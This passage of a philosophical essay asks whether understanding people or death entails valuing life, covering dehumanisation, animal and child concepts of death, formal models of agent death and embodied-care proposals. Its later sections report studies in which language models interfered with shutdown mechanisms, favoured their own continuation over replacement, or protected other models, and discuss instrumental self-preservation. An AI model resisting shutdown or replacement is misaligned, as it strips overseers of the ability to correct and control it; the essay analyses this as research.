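Tarasenko-Struc, in *Humanism: A Reconsideration* (2023), thinks many of Manne's examples are similar. The Isla Vista killer also wrote that women "think like beasts" and can't reason, so he may have seen them as human in some respects and not in others. Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer sophisticated emotions, such as nostalgia and admiration, to outsiders than to their own group, though researchers dispute some work in this field.

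Tarasenko-Struc separates a modest claim from a strong one. The modest claim is that seeing someone as human to any degree creates some disposition to treat that person humanely, though other motives can override it. The strong claim is that anyone who sees someone fully or clearly as human has a robust disposition to do so. If cruel people only partly see their victims as human, their cruelty refutes neither claim.

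Smith explains partial recognition differently. He thinks people can see their victims as wholly human and wholly subhuman at once, because the victims look human, but people they trust as experts say they are subhuman. A woman who took part in a deadly attack on Roma in Romania in 1993 told a reporter that Gypsies were "not really people", and then called them criminals, which only people can be. His clearest evidence comes from doctors who killed disabled children in Nazi Germany. One of them, Wilhelm Bayer, faced charges after the war over the murder of 56 children, and argued that a crime against humanity can only be committed against people.

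Smith's account makes it more plausible that some killers really deny their victims' humanity. But it doesn't help the argument much, because he also thinks the worst atrocities come from seeing someone as both human and subhuman, which makes them horrifying like a werewolf rather than just frightening like a wolf. If he is right, recognising a little more of a victim's humanity could make a person crueller.

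The strong claim therefore depends on what "fully" means, and on how anyone could tell whether a cruel man had fully recognised his victim. If humane treatment is the only sign of full recognition, no act of cruelty could count against the claim, and it is true by definition. Manne anticipated this problem. If seeing someone as human includes seeing that she deserves respect, the claim does little to explain why people who see her this way are disposed to treat her well. If it includes only facts about her mind, the claim could explain something, but it is much less likely to be true.

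Recognition in the moral sense is still useful for criticising injustice. *Humanism: A Defense* (Ng, 2021) defends humanism as a form of social criticism that identifies particular injustices as dehumanisation. A law that allows people to be sold denies their humanity, even if every buyer knows they are human. But explaining what is wrong with a law doesn't establish what a slaveowner, or a machine, has failed to perceive.

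Defenders of the strong claim could avoid making it true by definition by measuring recognition separately. They could test how accurately people describe someone's feelings, plans and attachments, then check whether the most accurate people also do the least harm. Gaita's bereaved woman would score badly. The swindler who telephoned the widower would score very well, since he knows better than most of the neighbours how lonely and ashamed the man is. If he still doesn't see the widower fully, the only thing he seems to miss is that the widower's suffering matters. Perhaps a person can fail to see that, but it is what the argument was supposed to prove.

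Tarasenko-Struc has a better answer, which he draws from Wittgenstein. He suggests that recognising someone means being emotionally open to her point of view, rather than classifying her. When a stranger on a train looks at you, her opinion of you seems to matter immediately, even if you then dismiss it. It would be very hard to treat her gaze merely as data for predicting what she will do next.

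This is a plausible description of human experience, and it isn't true merely by definition. But Tarasenko-Struc concedes that being open to people in this way can produce antipathy as well as sympathy, and he uses the description to support only the modest claim. A disposition that other motives always override would satisfy that claim, and nobody would call that valuing a life. A defender of the separability objection can also accept the description and reply that "recognition" now covers both understanding people and being moved by them. The two normally go together in human beings, but whether one can occur without the other, as is often said to happen in psychopathy, is an empirical question.

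### Which versions could apply to a machine

Nagel's argument could apply to any machine, with or without a body, that judged itself to have reasons and thought of itself as one among others equally real. But the argument works by extending to other people a concern that Ines already has for herself, and a machine might have no such concern. Suppose its final goal is to cover a desert with mirrors. That goal would be satisfied just as well if someone else laid them, so it is already impersonal in the way that Nagel requires. The machine could accept that everybody living in the desert is as real as itself and still pursue the goal, without the selfishness that Nagel's argument is directed at.

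The argument would be more relevant to a machine that regarded its own survival as a reason to resist being switched off. One could ask it why the survival of others is not a reason too. But it could give the egoist's answer, that each being has a reason to preserve itself.

Manne's account of motivation also suggests that a machine could understand people without valuing them. She accepts the view, which goes back to David Hume, that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire. In people, recognition connects with a capacity for empathy and with worries about status. A machine might have neither, so it might recognise people without pitying or resenting them. The people in the desert could still lose their homes to the mirrors, even though the machine had no grudge against them.

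The versions from Wittgenstein and Cavell presuppose a shared form of life more than a particular kind of body. Säätelä holds that one can show an attitude towards a soul only within a web of human relationships. A language model that writes "I'm so sorry for your loss" gives only weak evidence of such an attitude, because it learned the phrase from people who had one. Perhaps a machine could gain a place in that web if it lived among people for years and they thanked it, scolded it and relied on it.

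According to *Living our Skepticism of Others through Film*, Cavell holds that acknowledging someone also means revealing things about oneself that no human being can fail to know. A machine that had never been hurt would have few such things to reveal. If it knew that someone was hurt, it could still call an ambulance, and that person might care more about getting help than about what the machine could reveal about itself.

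Levinas and Hegel set the conditions that are hardest for a machine to meet. In *Otherwise than Being* (1974), Levinas wrote that only a being that eats can be for another, because real giving means taking the bread out of one's own mouth. Hegel's fighters prove that they are free by risking their lives, and a program with a backup copy doesn't take that risk when it lets someone delete it. On both accounts, a recogniser must have a life of its own that it can lose or give up. A machine without such a life would be the wrong kind of being, even if it reasoned well and overlooked no fact about other people. It might still learn in some other way what a person loses by dying.

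## What it is to understand death

A machine that is not alive might still learn what a person loses by dying. How much it would have to learn depends on what the concept of death includes. Psychologists have worked this out in most detail for children, who acquire the concept in parts over several years.

### What children learn

Researchers usually look for four parts of an understanding of death, which *A New Instrument to Assess Children’s Understanding of Death* lists as universality, irreversibility, non-functionality and causality. Universality means that every living thing dies, and irreversibility means that the dead don't come back to life. Non-functionality means that a dead person's body and mind no longer work, so the dead can't walk, eat or feel cold. Causality means that death has causes, which in a mature understanding are ultimately kinds of damage that a body can't survive.

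Very young children tend to think of death as something like sleep or illness. According to *Why chimpanzees carry dead infants* (Lonsdorf, Wilson and colleagues, 2020), most children understand most parts of the concept of death by age seven, though they learn what causes death later and at more varied ages. The philosopher Susana Monsó writes in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* (2019) that children fully master the concept at about age ten on average.

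Liu and Liu (2024), in *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*, interviewed 114 Chinese kindergarten children aged five and six. About 68% had a mature grasp of irreversibility, 61% of causality, 57% of non-functionality and 55% of universality. A child had to answer all five questions on irreversibility correctly to count as mature, and those who made mistakes often thought a spell or medicine might bring a dead person back. Most of the children who had trouble with universality thought they would not die themselves, and one reason they gave was "I'm still young!"

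Causality came second in this study, although other researchers find that children learn it last. The scoring probably explains the difference. Children earned points for naming causes such as old age, illness or a falling brick, and a child can do that without knowing how any of these stops a body from working.

When the interviewer asked whether a dead person still grieves, some children said yes, and one reason they gave was that she would miss her parents. This answer is scored as a mistake about non-functionality. But a child who gives it has tried to imagine death from the dead person's point of view, while a child who correctly says no may only have learned a rule. Liu and Liu connect the answer about missing parents with empathy.

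So a child with a higher score knows more facts about death, but death doesn't necessarily matter more to that child. A language model could get full marks, since people have written down all of these facts many times. Knowledge and feeling do seem to be connected in children, because how they grieve appears to depend on what they know about death, but those children were already attached to the person who died.

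### The least an animal needs to know

Martin Heidegger held that only human beings can experience death as death. Monsó thinks philosophers have made such claims too easily, by asking whether animals have the concept of death that educated adults have. She instead asks what minimum would count as understanding death.

Reacting to corpses isn't enough. Ants carry their dead out of the nest, but they do so because dead ants give off oleic acid. If an experimenter sprays a live ant with the acid, the others carry her out too, even though she is moving. They can pick out dead ants without recognising them as dead. To have what Monsó calls a minimal concept of death, an animal must classify some dead individuals as dead with some reliability, and by "dead" it must understand that an individual:

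1. belongs to a kind that the animal expects to have "the cluster of functions characteristic of living beings";
2. lacks those functions;
3. cannot recover them.

This definition keeps only non-functionality and irreversibility. Monsó argues that universality is unnecessary because, if people discovered tomorrow that some of them would never die, the news that Smith had died would still mean what it means today. The definition leaves out causality because someone can know what arthritis is without knowing what causes it. It also allows for religious belief. A woman who expects to be reincarnated expects a new body, so she still thinks her current one will stop functioning for good.

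The functions in the definition are whichever ones the animal knows about, such as moving, eating or playing. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020), in *Death is common, so is understanding it*, conclude that an animal doesn't need a theory of mind to have a concept of death. An animal that has no idea others think can't be expected to notice that a dead companion has stopped thinking. If Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró are right, a creature could understand death, at least minimally, without being aware of other minds.

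The best-documented example comes from Gombe National Park in Tanzania, where Lonsdorf and colleagues collected 33 cases of chimpanzees carrying dead infants. In every observed case in which a mother could get to her infant's body, she carried it. The median time was just under two days and the longest was more than 15. The mothers' behaviour counts against the explanation that they don't realise the infant is dead. Nearly all soon began to carry the body in ways that would be uncomfortable or harmful for a live infant, such as in the mouth, draped around the neck or dragged along the ground. They don't carry sick or injured infants like that.

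If chimpanzee mothers carried dead infants to see whether they would recover, inexperienced mothers should have carried them for longer. Lonsdorf and colleagues found no such pattern, but 22 cases are too few to rule it out. They conclude that chimpanzees understand non-functionality and, since mothers eventually abandon the body, irreversibility too. The conclusion about irreversibility is weaker, since a mother might leave a body because it is falling apart, even if she thinks the infant could recover.

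The main philosophical dispute is also about irreversibility. The psychologists Sarah Brosnan and Jennifer Vonk argue that an animal must grasp that something can cease to exist and that its absence is permanent, which would take fairly abstract thought. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró reply that death looks like an absence mainly to people whose society takes corpses out of sight, whereas for a wild animal a corpse is a broken body lying on the ground. They think the animal only has to reclassify the individual as something it doesn't expect to behave like a living animal.

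Thomason and Allen (2026) point out in *Susana Monsó's Playing Possum*, a review of Monsó's later book, that an animal can reverse such a reclassification. Monsó imagines a lion that would be surprised if the gazelle it had killed got up and ran away. Its surprise would show that it hadn't expected this, but it could then simply reclassify the gazelle as alive. A doctor whose patient sat up in the mortuary would also change her mind, but she would conclude that he had never been dead. Someone who grasps irreversibility ought to conclude this, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether the lion does.

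When a predator catches a Virginia opossum, the opossum's heart slows, its tongue turns blue and its glands give off a smell of rot. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró infer that these traits evolved to fool predators that have a concept of death, because they have little in common except being signs of death. The opossum itself doesn't need the concept. But Thomason and Allen note that the opossum seems too rotten to eat, as well as dead. A predator that avoided rotten-smelling meat by instinct would also leave it alone, so the smell, at least, might deter predators that have no concept of death.

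Neither side in the dispute about lions makes grief part of understanding death. In 2018 an orca nicknamed Tahlequah made news around the world by carrying her dead calf for 17 days. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró observe that nobody would have reported it if she had let the calf sink and swum away, although she might have understood its death equally well. An animal that knows another has died may be pleased to move up in the group, or hungry, or sorry to have lost its favourite grooming partner.

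Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró think some emotion is necessary for learning the concept of death, since an animal that felt nothing would have no motive to pay attention to the dying. But that emotion can be hunger, so this claim about how understanding develops helps defenders of the necessity claim less than it may first appear to. In their view, large predators are among the animals most likely to understand death, because they see hundreds of deaths and have a strong interest in each one.

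### Death in a formal model

Chimpanzees may understand the deaths of others without knowing that they will die themselves. The opposite case, understanding only one's own death, exists in mathematics. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death for an agent that takes actions and receives percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent is a rule for choosing actions. It dies when percepts permanently stop arriving, because the rule then has no input and the agent never acts again.

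Suppose that an agent is about to open a door. Its model of the environment gives a probability of 0.6 to hearing a bell and 0.3 to hearing nothing, and there are no other possible percepts. (Hearing nothing is still a percept.) The probabilities add up to 0.9, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. In general, if the agent has a history *h* and takes action *a*, the probability of death in environment ν is

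$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where the sum covers every possible percept *e*. AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer could run exactly, has such gaps in its model for a technical reason. It considers every environment that a program could describe, including programs that stop without producing another percept, and no general method can tell in advance which programs will stop.

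A more obvious way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept for ever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided that the reward in the permanent state is zero. Expected reward is a sum of possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability, so leaving out everything after death gives the same total as adding zeros. An agent can therefore take account of its own death correctly even if nothing in its program represents death.

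If death is worth 0 to an agent, subtracting the same amount from every reward can make it choose to die. Suppose an agent on a ledge can either carry on for ten more steps, receiving 0.2 for each, or step off and die. Carrying on is worth 2 and dying is worth 0, so it carries on. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each step is worth −0.8 and carrying on is worth −8. Dying is still worth 0, because a dead agent receives no rewards, so the agent steps off.

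| Rewards | Ten more steps | Stepping off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a step | 2 | 0 | Live |
| 1 less for each step | −8 | 0 | Die |
| 1 less for each step, and −1 for each step spent dead | −8 | −10 | Live |

Normally, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change what such an agent does. Given two ten-step paths, one with rewards of 0.2 per step and the other with rewards of 0.3, it would take the second before and after the change. Death is an exception because its value stays at zero while all the other values shift. In the last row of the table, death has an explicit reward that shifts too, so the subtraction again makes no difference to the agent's choice.

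Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows the true probabilities. The agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and at least one action has some expected reward. If rewards are always negative, it seeks death whenever it can. The researchers tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they admit such an agent would be dangerous in other ways.

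Even the agent with positive rewards doesn't treat its life as precious. It will take a jump that kills it half the time and otherwise leads to ten steps with a reward of 0.5 each. The jump is worth 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 it would get by not jumping.

### Why AIXI grows surer of surviving

AIXI has to learn the true probabilities. Suppose that each step on its path carries a 10% risk of death, and that it considers only two hypotheses, which it initially thinks are equally likely. The first is that each step carries this risk. The second is the same except that death can't happen. (The real AIXI weighs infinitely many hypotheses.) Each time it survives a step, the odds of the risky hypothesis fall by a tenth.

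| Steps survived | Probability of the risky hypothesis | Estimated risk of the next step | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

The only evidence that could support the risky hypothesis is the agent's own death, and the agent can't learn from that. Out of 1,000 such agents on the risky path, about five would survive 50 steps, and each of them would be almost certain that the path was safe. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimate of its risk of dying gets to zero, whatever the true risk is.

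This inference is reasonable, because a long run of survival is evidence of safety. But people can also learn from the deaths of others, as when a climber who has never fallen reads the names on a memorial. AIXI could see the same memorial, but the theorem would still apply because it covers any history of percepts. The hypothesis that other climbers die and AIXI doesn't would predict the memorial just as well, and it would become more probable with every step. AIXI would be much like the kindergarten children who knew that people die but didn't include themselves.

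An important limit of the result is that AIXI becomes confident only about the actions it takes. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, it can avoid the cliff forever, because without jumping it never gets evidence against its belief that jumping would kill it. Martin and colleagues also warn that agents people could actually build may behave differently.

### Reasons to stay switched on

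AIXI avoids death because it can collect reward only while it is alive. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with almost any goal have a similar reason to survive. The machine whose goal is to cover a desert with mirrors, for example, can lay more mirrors only if it keeps running. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if its designers gave it no interest in its own survival.

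Philosophers call such a reason instrumental, because survival is only a means to something else. Bostrom compares it to people's reasons for filing a tax return, which most do without feeling any drive to. The reason disappears when survival stops being useful, as when a machine is switched off but an identical one takes over its work. An agent that receives −0.8 for every step it lives never has such a reason. This is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, because he claims only that survival helps with a wide range of goals.

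*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials testing 13 language models for this behaviour. Some of the models sometimes interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down, apparently to finish a simple task. Some did so even when instructed not to, in one setup 97% of the time. The results varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions.

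Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about which instruction had priority. When the researchers made clear that shutting down took priority over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials. It did the same when they told it that a newer model would replace it. Schlatter and colleagues' clarified instructions were less effective, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test.

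One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected in a reply that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its work is doing exactly what Bostrom's argument predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweigh its reason to avoid shutdown. Both explanations fit the results, and under either, the behaviour gives little sign that the model values its existence for its own sake.

Other tests are designed to separate self-preservation from confusion about the task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the same model in two roles, as a system facing replacement and as the proposed replacement, and gives it the same performance figures each time. An unbiased model should make the same recommendation in both roles. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2% better, which made either choice easiest to justify. This is better evidence that a model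 favors itself, although it could also be playing its assigned role, as a lawyer does.

Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing about saving loved ones and strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Such an aversion, if it exists, would be closer to valuing another's existence than anything in the shutdown tests.

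*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and rates their evidence of self-preservation as weakly positive. It concludes that the studies can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler habits that the test scenarios bring out. *SurvAIval* (2026) cautions about what to count as self-preservation, since an agent can object to a shutdown and still carry it out.

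### Knowing about a death and minding it

When the agent on the ledge switched from choosing to live to choosing to die, only the rewards had changed. Its beliefs were the same, and it predicted the same percepts with the same probabilities. Its knowledge of death was therefore compatible with opposite attitudes to dying, and neither attitude required it to believe that any life, its own or anyone else's, had value.

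The same is true of other people's deaths. Suppose two machines control a sluice gate above a meadow. Both know that opening it now, rather than waiting an hour, carries a 5% chance of drowning a shepherd. Opening it now earns 1 unit of reward. The first machine's reward doesn't depend on the shepherd, so it opens the gate. The second loses 100 units if he drowns, an expected loss of 5, so it waits. They agree about every fact, including how likely he is to die and what dying is.

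A defender of the necessity claim could reply that the first machine's knowledge is still incomplete, because none of the psychologists' components covers what the shepherd would have had if he had lived. In his essay *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that losing this is what makes death bad, even for someone who feels nothing afterwards. The machine should certainly know what the shepherd would lose, but it could predict everything he would have done with the rest of his life and still open the gate. Whether the badness of such a loss is a further thing to know is the same question that was disputed in the case of the drowned fisherman.

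The defender could also deny that the second machine values the shepherd's life, because with a penalty of 10 instead of 100, the expected loss would be only 0.5 and it would open the gate too. But putting a number on a life doesn't settle whether the machine values it, since governments also do this when they decide which roads to make safer. A better test is to let the machine block news of a drowning from reaching whatever calculates its reward. A machine whose only goal is a high total will block the news and open the gate, but blocking the news won't help a machine whose goal is to keep the shepherd alive.

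## Whether only a being that can die can care

Neither of the machines at the sluice gate can drown. Some philosophers would call this the most important fact about them. In their view, a being with nothing to lose can't care about anything, and a being that cares about nothing can't understand what it is doing, however well it predicts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being understands something only if things matter to it.
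2. Things matter only to a being that has something to lose.
3. Present machines have nothing to lose.
4. So present machines don't understand anything.

If caring or understanding requires having one's own life to lose, only a mortal being can do either. Even a sound version of this argument would support only part of the necessity claim, since a being that values its own life may be indifferent to everyone else's. The swindler who telephoned the widower, for example, is mortal but was indifferent to his victim.

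### Heidegger and Haugeland

The idea that mattering is tied to mortality comes mostly from Martin Heidegger, who started from everyday tools. As Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) explains, a cobbler knows a hammer mainly through what it is for, which is attaching soles. The soles are for shoes, and the shoes are for someone who needs them. This chain of purposes has to stop somewhere, and Heidegger thought it stops with a being that has to work out how to exist and that will die. He called this being Dasein, an ordinary German word for existence, by which he meant human beings.

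In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger describes death as Dasein's "ownmost possibility". Nobody else can do a person's dying for her, and facing this lets her see her life as her own to shape. He argues that death remains an issue for her even when she isn't thinking about it or is indifferent to it.

Heidegger also calls death "non-relational", and he thinks facing it pulls a person away from the crowd and its opinions. He discusses concern for others elsewhere in the book, but a person could face their own death without valuing anyone else's life.

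The American philosopher John Haugeland, a student of Hubert Dreyfus, applied these ideas to computers in his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, describes one of his examples, in which a woman is walking across a campus with her tame white rat when a dog frightens it. The rat runs so far up her trouser leg that any movement might crush it, so she "very sheepishly" lets down her jeans and pulls it out. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. To choose the right one, a translator has to see that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland thought that to understand embarrassment, a being must have a sense of itself that events can awkwardly compromise. He thought that computers "don't give a damn" and so have no such sense.

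Another of his examples is a fable by Aesop. A snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. After the snake bites all his animals, the farmer brings it sweets and proposes that they forget the matter, since they are now even. The snake refuses, because the farmer can never forget his son and the snake can never forget its tail. A reader who thought the loss of a son could be evened out like any other loss would find the farmer's offer sensible and miss the point.

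Language models can now choose the German word for "bashful" and explain why the snake refuses. If Haugeland meant that no machine could do this without a self that events can injure, either he was wrong or the models have such a self, which few people believe. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* pointed out that Haugeland hadn't established that a system must simulate this kind of personal involvement to understand it, and that even if it must, it could simulate the involvement without having it. Similarly, a man who has never blushed could learn from novels when other people do.

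*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends his view against the apparent counterexample of language models. It rejects "additive" theories, on which some beings have caring in addition to an understanding that machines might share. It proposes a "transformative" theory instead, on which nothing understands without caring and taking responsibility, so a model that picks the right word is doing something other than understanding. This preserves the premise that understanding requires caring. But the premise then doesn't predict what machines will be unable to do, and anyone who uses "understanding" for the ability to explain the fable can reject it.

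Haugeland later gave a different argument, about responsibility. In an interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he says that a thought can be about something only if it can be wrong about that thing. Scientists take this risk deliberately, by holding theories that only some experimental results would fit. Someone who didn't mind whether theory and observation agreed couldn't be a scientist. If the two still disagree despite every effort to reconcile them, a scientist may have to face giving up the whole theory. Haugeland compares this crisis to what Heidegger called anxiety.

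This example is persuasive, but the scientist stands to lose a theory and perhaps thirty years of work, which an immortal astronomer could lose too. Haugeland read Heidegger's "death" as something like the collapse of a whole way of making sense of the world, though many Heidegger scholars reject this reading. On Haugeland's reading, the argument requires commitments that can fail, but not a body that can die.

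Haugeland was confident that computers can't take responsibility, because a machine can't refuse to run its highest-priority program, whereas people can refuse the rules they are given. He called it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that someone who acts on conscience is only following a higher-priority rule. But his reply to the philosopher John Searle in the same interview counts against this argument. Searle had argued that a man who follows English rules for manipulating Chinese sentences doesn't thereby understand Chinese, so a computer doesn't either. Haugeland replied that nobody expected the part that follows the rules to understand, only the whole system. By the same reasoning, a system might be able to refuse an order even though its processor can't refuse an instruction, just as a conscientious objector can refuse an order even though their nerve cells can't disobey the laws of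 chemistry.

### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith adopted Haugeland's phrase when he separated reckoning from judgment. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes his description of judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, which he thought requires caring about the world. In his view, a system can't even recognise a cup as an object unless it cares in this way and takes itself to be a knower. He held that judgment needs something at stake, but he didn't make mortality a condition.

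One objection to Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment is that machines now do work that people said needed judgment. Melanie Mitchell counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and fluent conversation as reckoning. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians used to say that choosing a promising approach to such a problem took judgment. Defenders of Cantwell Smith can say that it turned out to be reckoning, but people have moved the boundary before. In the eighteenth century, feats of mental arithmetic were a sign of genius, but people began to call calculation mindless once machines could do it. Each revision may have been correct, but Cantwell Smith gives no rule for telling in advance which tasks need judgment, so his distinction can't be used to predict what machines will fail to do.

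The argument may still describe a real danger. A New York lawyer who replied to Mitchell's essay complains that firms use reckoning tools where they need judgment, and that some have filed unchecked citations to court cases that the software invented. It didn't matter to the software whether the cases existed, but the attorneys who signed the filings didn't check them even though they were mortal and had careers to lose.

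Mitchell also quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who said that robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less". This shouldn't reassure us, because Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to survive doesn't assume that anything matters to the machine.

The claim that present machines have nothing to lose has also become harder to assess. In 2023, Epoché Magazine published the claim that computers don't contemplate the possibility of someone switching them off. Some language models now interfere with a shutdown to finish a task, so they at least act like systems with something to lose. Mitchell thinks chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. She may be right, but this is no longer obvious from their behaviour.

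### Whether limited time is what makes things matter

Perhaps caring needs only a goal. Suppose a machine is covering a desert with mirrors and a sandstorm breaks them. By the standard of the machine's goal, this is a serious loss. If such a loss is enough for something to matter to the machine, it can have much to lose without being able to die. Anyone who argues that caring requires mortality therefore has to show that losing one's life is different from other losses. The most developed attempts come from philosophers who asked what immortality would do to human beings.

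In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who took an elixir of life at 42 and has stayed that age for 300 years. She is now bored and cold, and she refuses the next dose and dies. Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would end up like her. If her character stays the same, everything that could happen and make sense to a person like her will eventually have happened already. If it changes enough for her to find new interests, it is unclear why the woman she is now should look forward to that life.

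One reply is that boredom depends on the individual. Some pleasures, such as music and friendship, can be repeated many times without becoming dull, and memories fade. Elina presumably cared about many things for a long time, so her story suggests that an immortal can stop caring, not that it would never start. A machine that lays its ten-billionth mirror as readily as its first doesn't get bored. A defender might answer that a being incapable of boredom was never interested in anything. That may be true, but it would make the capacity for boredom, rather than mortality, the condition for caring.

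Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that an eternal life would "in a sense, be no life at all". His argument doesn't rely on boredom, and *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* (Ferrero, 2015) sets out its main steps. People understand loss, danger and harm in relation to death, and without those ideas it is unclear what safety or benefit would mean. People also make every decision knowing that their time is limited, so they have to set priorities. Without priorities, it is doubtful that values would guide them at all. A student may find it hard to choose between medicine and the cello, but she would hardly need to choose if she could practise medicine for 200 years and then take up the cello.

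Ferrero replies that the argument depends on opportunities being scarce, and that although mortality usually makes them scarce, they could be scarce in an endless life too. Pain and betrayal hurt when they happen, however much time lies ahead. A choice can also rule out other options permanently. Suppose an immortal father has to choose between hearing his daughter's first concert and helping a friend who is moving abroad that evening. He will never get another chance at the one he misses, so he has to decide which matters more.

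This reply seems right, and it applies to machines. An AI agent that runs a power station can't go back and redo an afternoon in which it made a mistake, even if it has backup copies and will never wear out. People also talk past one another partly because they mean different things by "immortal", according to a post from IEET, a technology think tank. Scheffler's argument is about lives that can't end. A program with backups could run indefinitely, but it would end if somebody deleted every copy.

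Scheffler makes an argument in *Fear, Death, and Confidence* that is more useful to defenders of the necessity claim. He argues that people's confidence in their values depends far more on others surviving them than on their own survival. A woman working on a cure that will take eighty years would probably lose heart if she learned that everyone would die soon after her. Unlike Heidegger's account of death, this connects having values with the lives of others. But it describes what human beings value, and the mirror machine's project would go just as well if nobody were left.

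### Building a machine with something to lose

If machines don't care because they have nothing to lose, engineers could try to give them something to lose. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Damasio, a neuroscientist who studied patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, holds that feelings grow out of homeostasis, the process of keeping a body's internal states within the range it needs to survive. Engineers normally make robots as tough as they can. Man and Damasio suggested soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could detect a tear or a rise in temperature and would have to look after itself. Its equivalent of feelings would be its ongoing assessment of how well it was doing.

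The important property here is vulnerability, which means that damage to something makes it less able to deal with that damage. A robot that slowed down as its battery ran low would be vulnerable in this sense, because it would take longer to reach the charger and might not get there at all. A phone's camera is not vulnerable to a low battery in this way, since it takes photographs about as well at 10% charge as at 90%.

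Epoché Magazine suggests artificial selection as another route. Breeders changed animals for centuries without knowing how heredity worked, and developers could likewise keep choosing the models that respond best to limits of time and resources. But because developers select by behaviour, they would get models that act as if things mattered to them, and might still not know whether anything did.

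Neither proposal explains why a vulnerable machine would care about anyone else. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, try to explain this in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They begin with an agent that is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs and even its way of choosing actions. Unless it works to prevent this, it will drift towards a state in which it can never act again. They argue that to avoid that state for as long as possible, it should maximise its empowerment, roughly the range of different futures its actions can reliably bring about.

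A simple case shows how empowerment could lead an agent to protect someone. Suppose a robot on a riverbank can bring about any of four situations by evening. If its actions always have the expected results, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A ferryman who will take it across the river raises the number of situations to eight, and its empowerment to 3 bits. If he dies, the robot's empowerment falls back to 2 bits. If the robot breaks down for good, only one situation is possible, and its empowerment is 0 bits. So it has a reason to keep itself working and to keep the ferryman alive.

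But the robot would also have 3 bits if it forced the ferryman to row, and he may add nothing once somebody builds a bridge. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that coercion usually backfires in an unpredictable world where agents depend on one another, because it narrows everyone's options in the long run. They add that a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings, and may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself and look after them. Even if it does, the necessity claim also covers valuing the life of an old ferryman who can no longer row, and he is neither useful nor reliable.

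The steps of the argument have very different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Agents that regulate internal states can behave flexibly | Simulations |
| Agents that seek varied futures avoid states they can never leave | Mathematics and simulations |
| Staying alive for long is best served by maximising empowerment | Argument |
| Helping others usually increases one's own empowerment | Argument |
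| Agents come to treat reliable partners as part of themselves | Argument |
| Agents that include a partner's needs in their own will help | Simulations |

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent with no explicit goal of helping gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more. The agent was maximising the variety of future states and actions, and it gave up this freedom when the pet's states were among those it represented. The pet's freedom therefore already counted towards what the agent was maximising, so the simulation doesn't show how an agent would come to count the pet in the first place.

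They also concede that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. That could be true of some agents, but an agent's stake in the world is useful to people only if it includes a stake in what happens to them.

### The food-sharing experiments

Brown capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man (2025) turned this into a task for reinforcement learning agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait for it. Each has an energy level that is either High or Low. At every step, a High level has a 10% chance of falling to Low, where it stays until the agent gets food. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the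 food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and a new one begins.

The Possessor's reward is the amount by which its drive falls from one step to the next. Drive measures how far an agent is from the state it needs to be in:

$$D = -\ln P^*(s)$$

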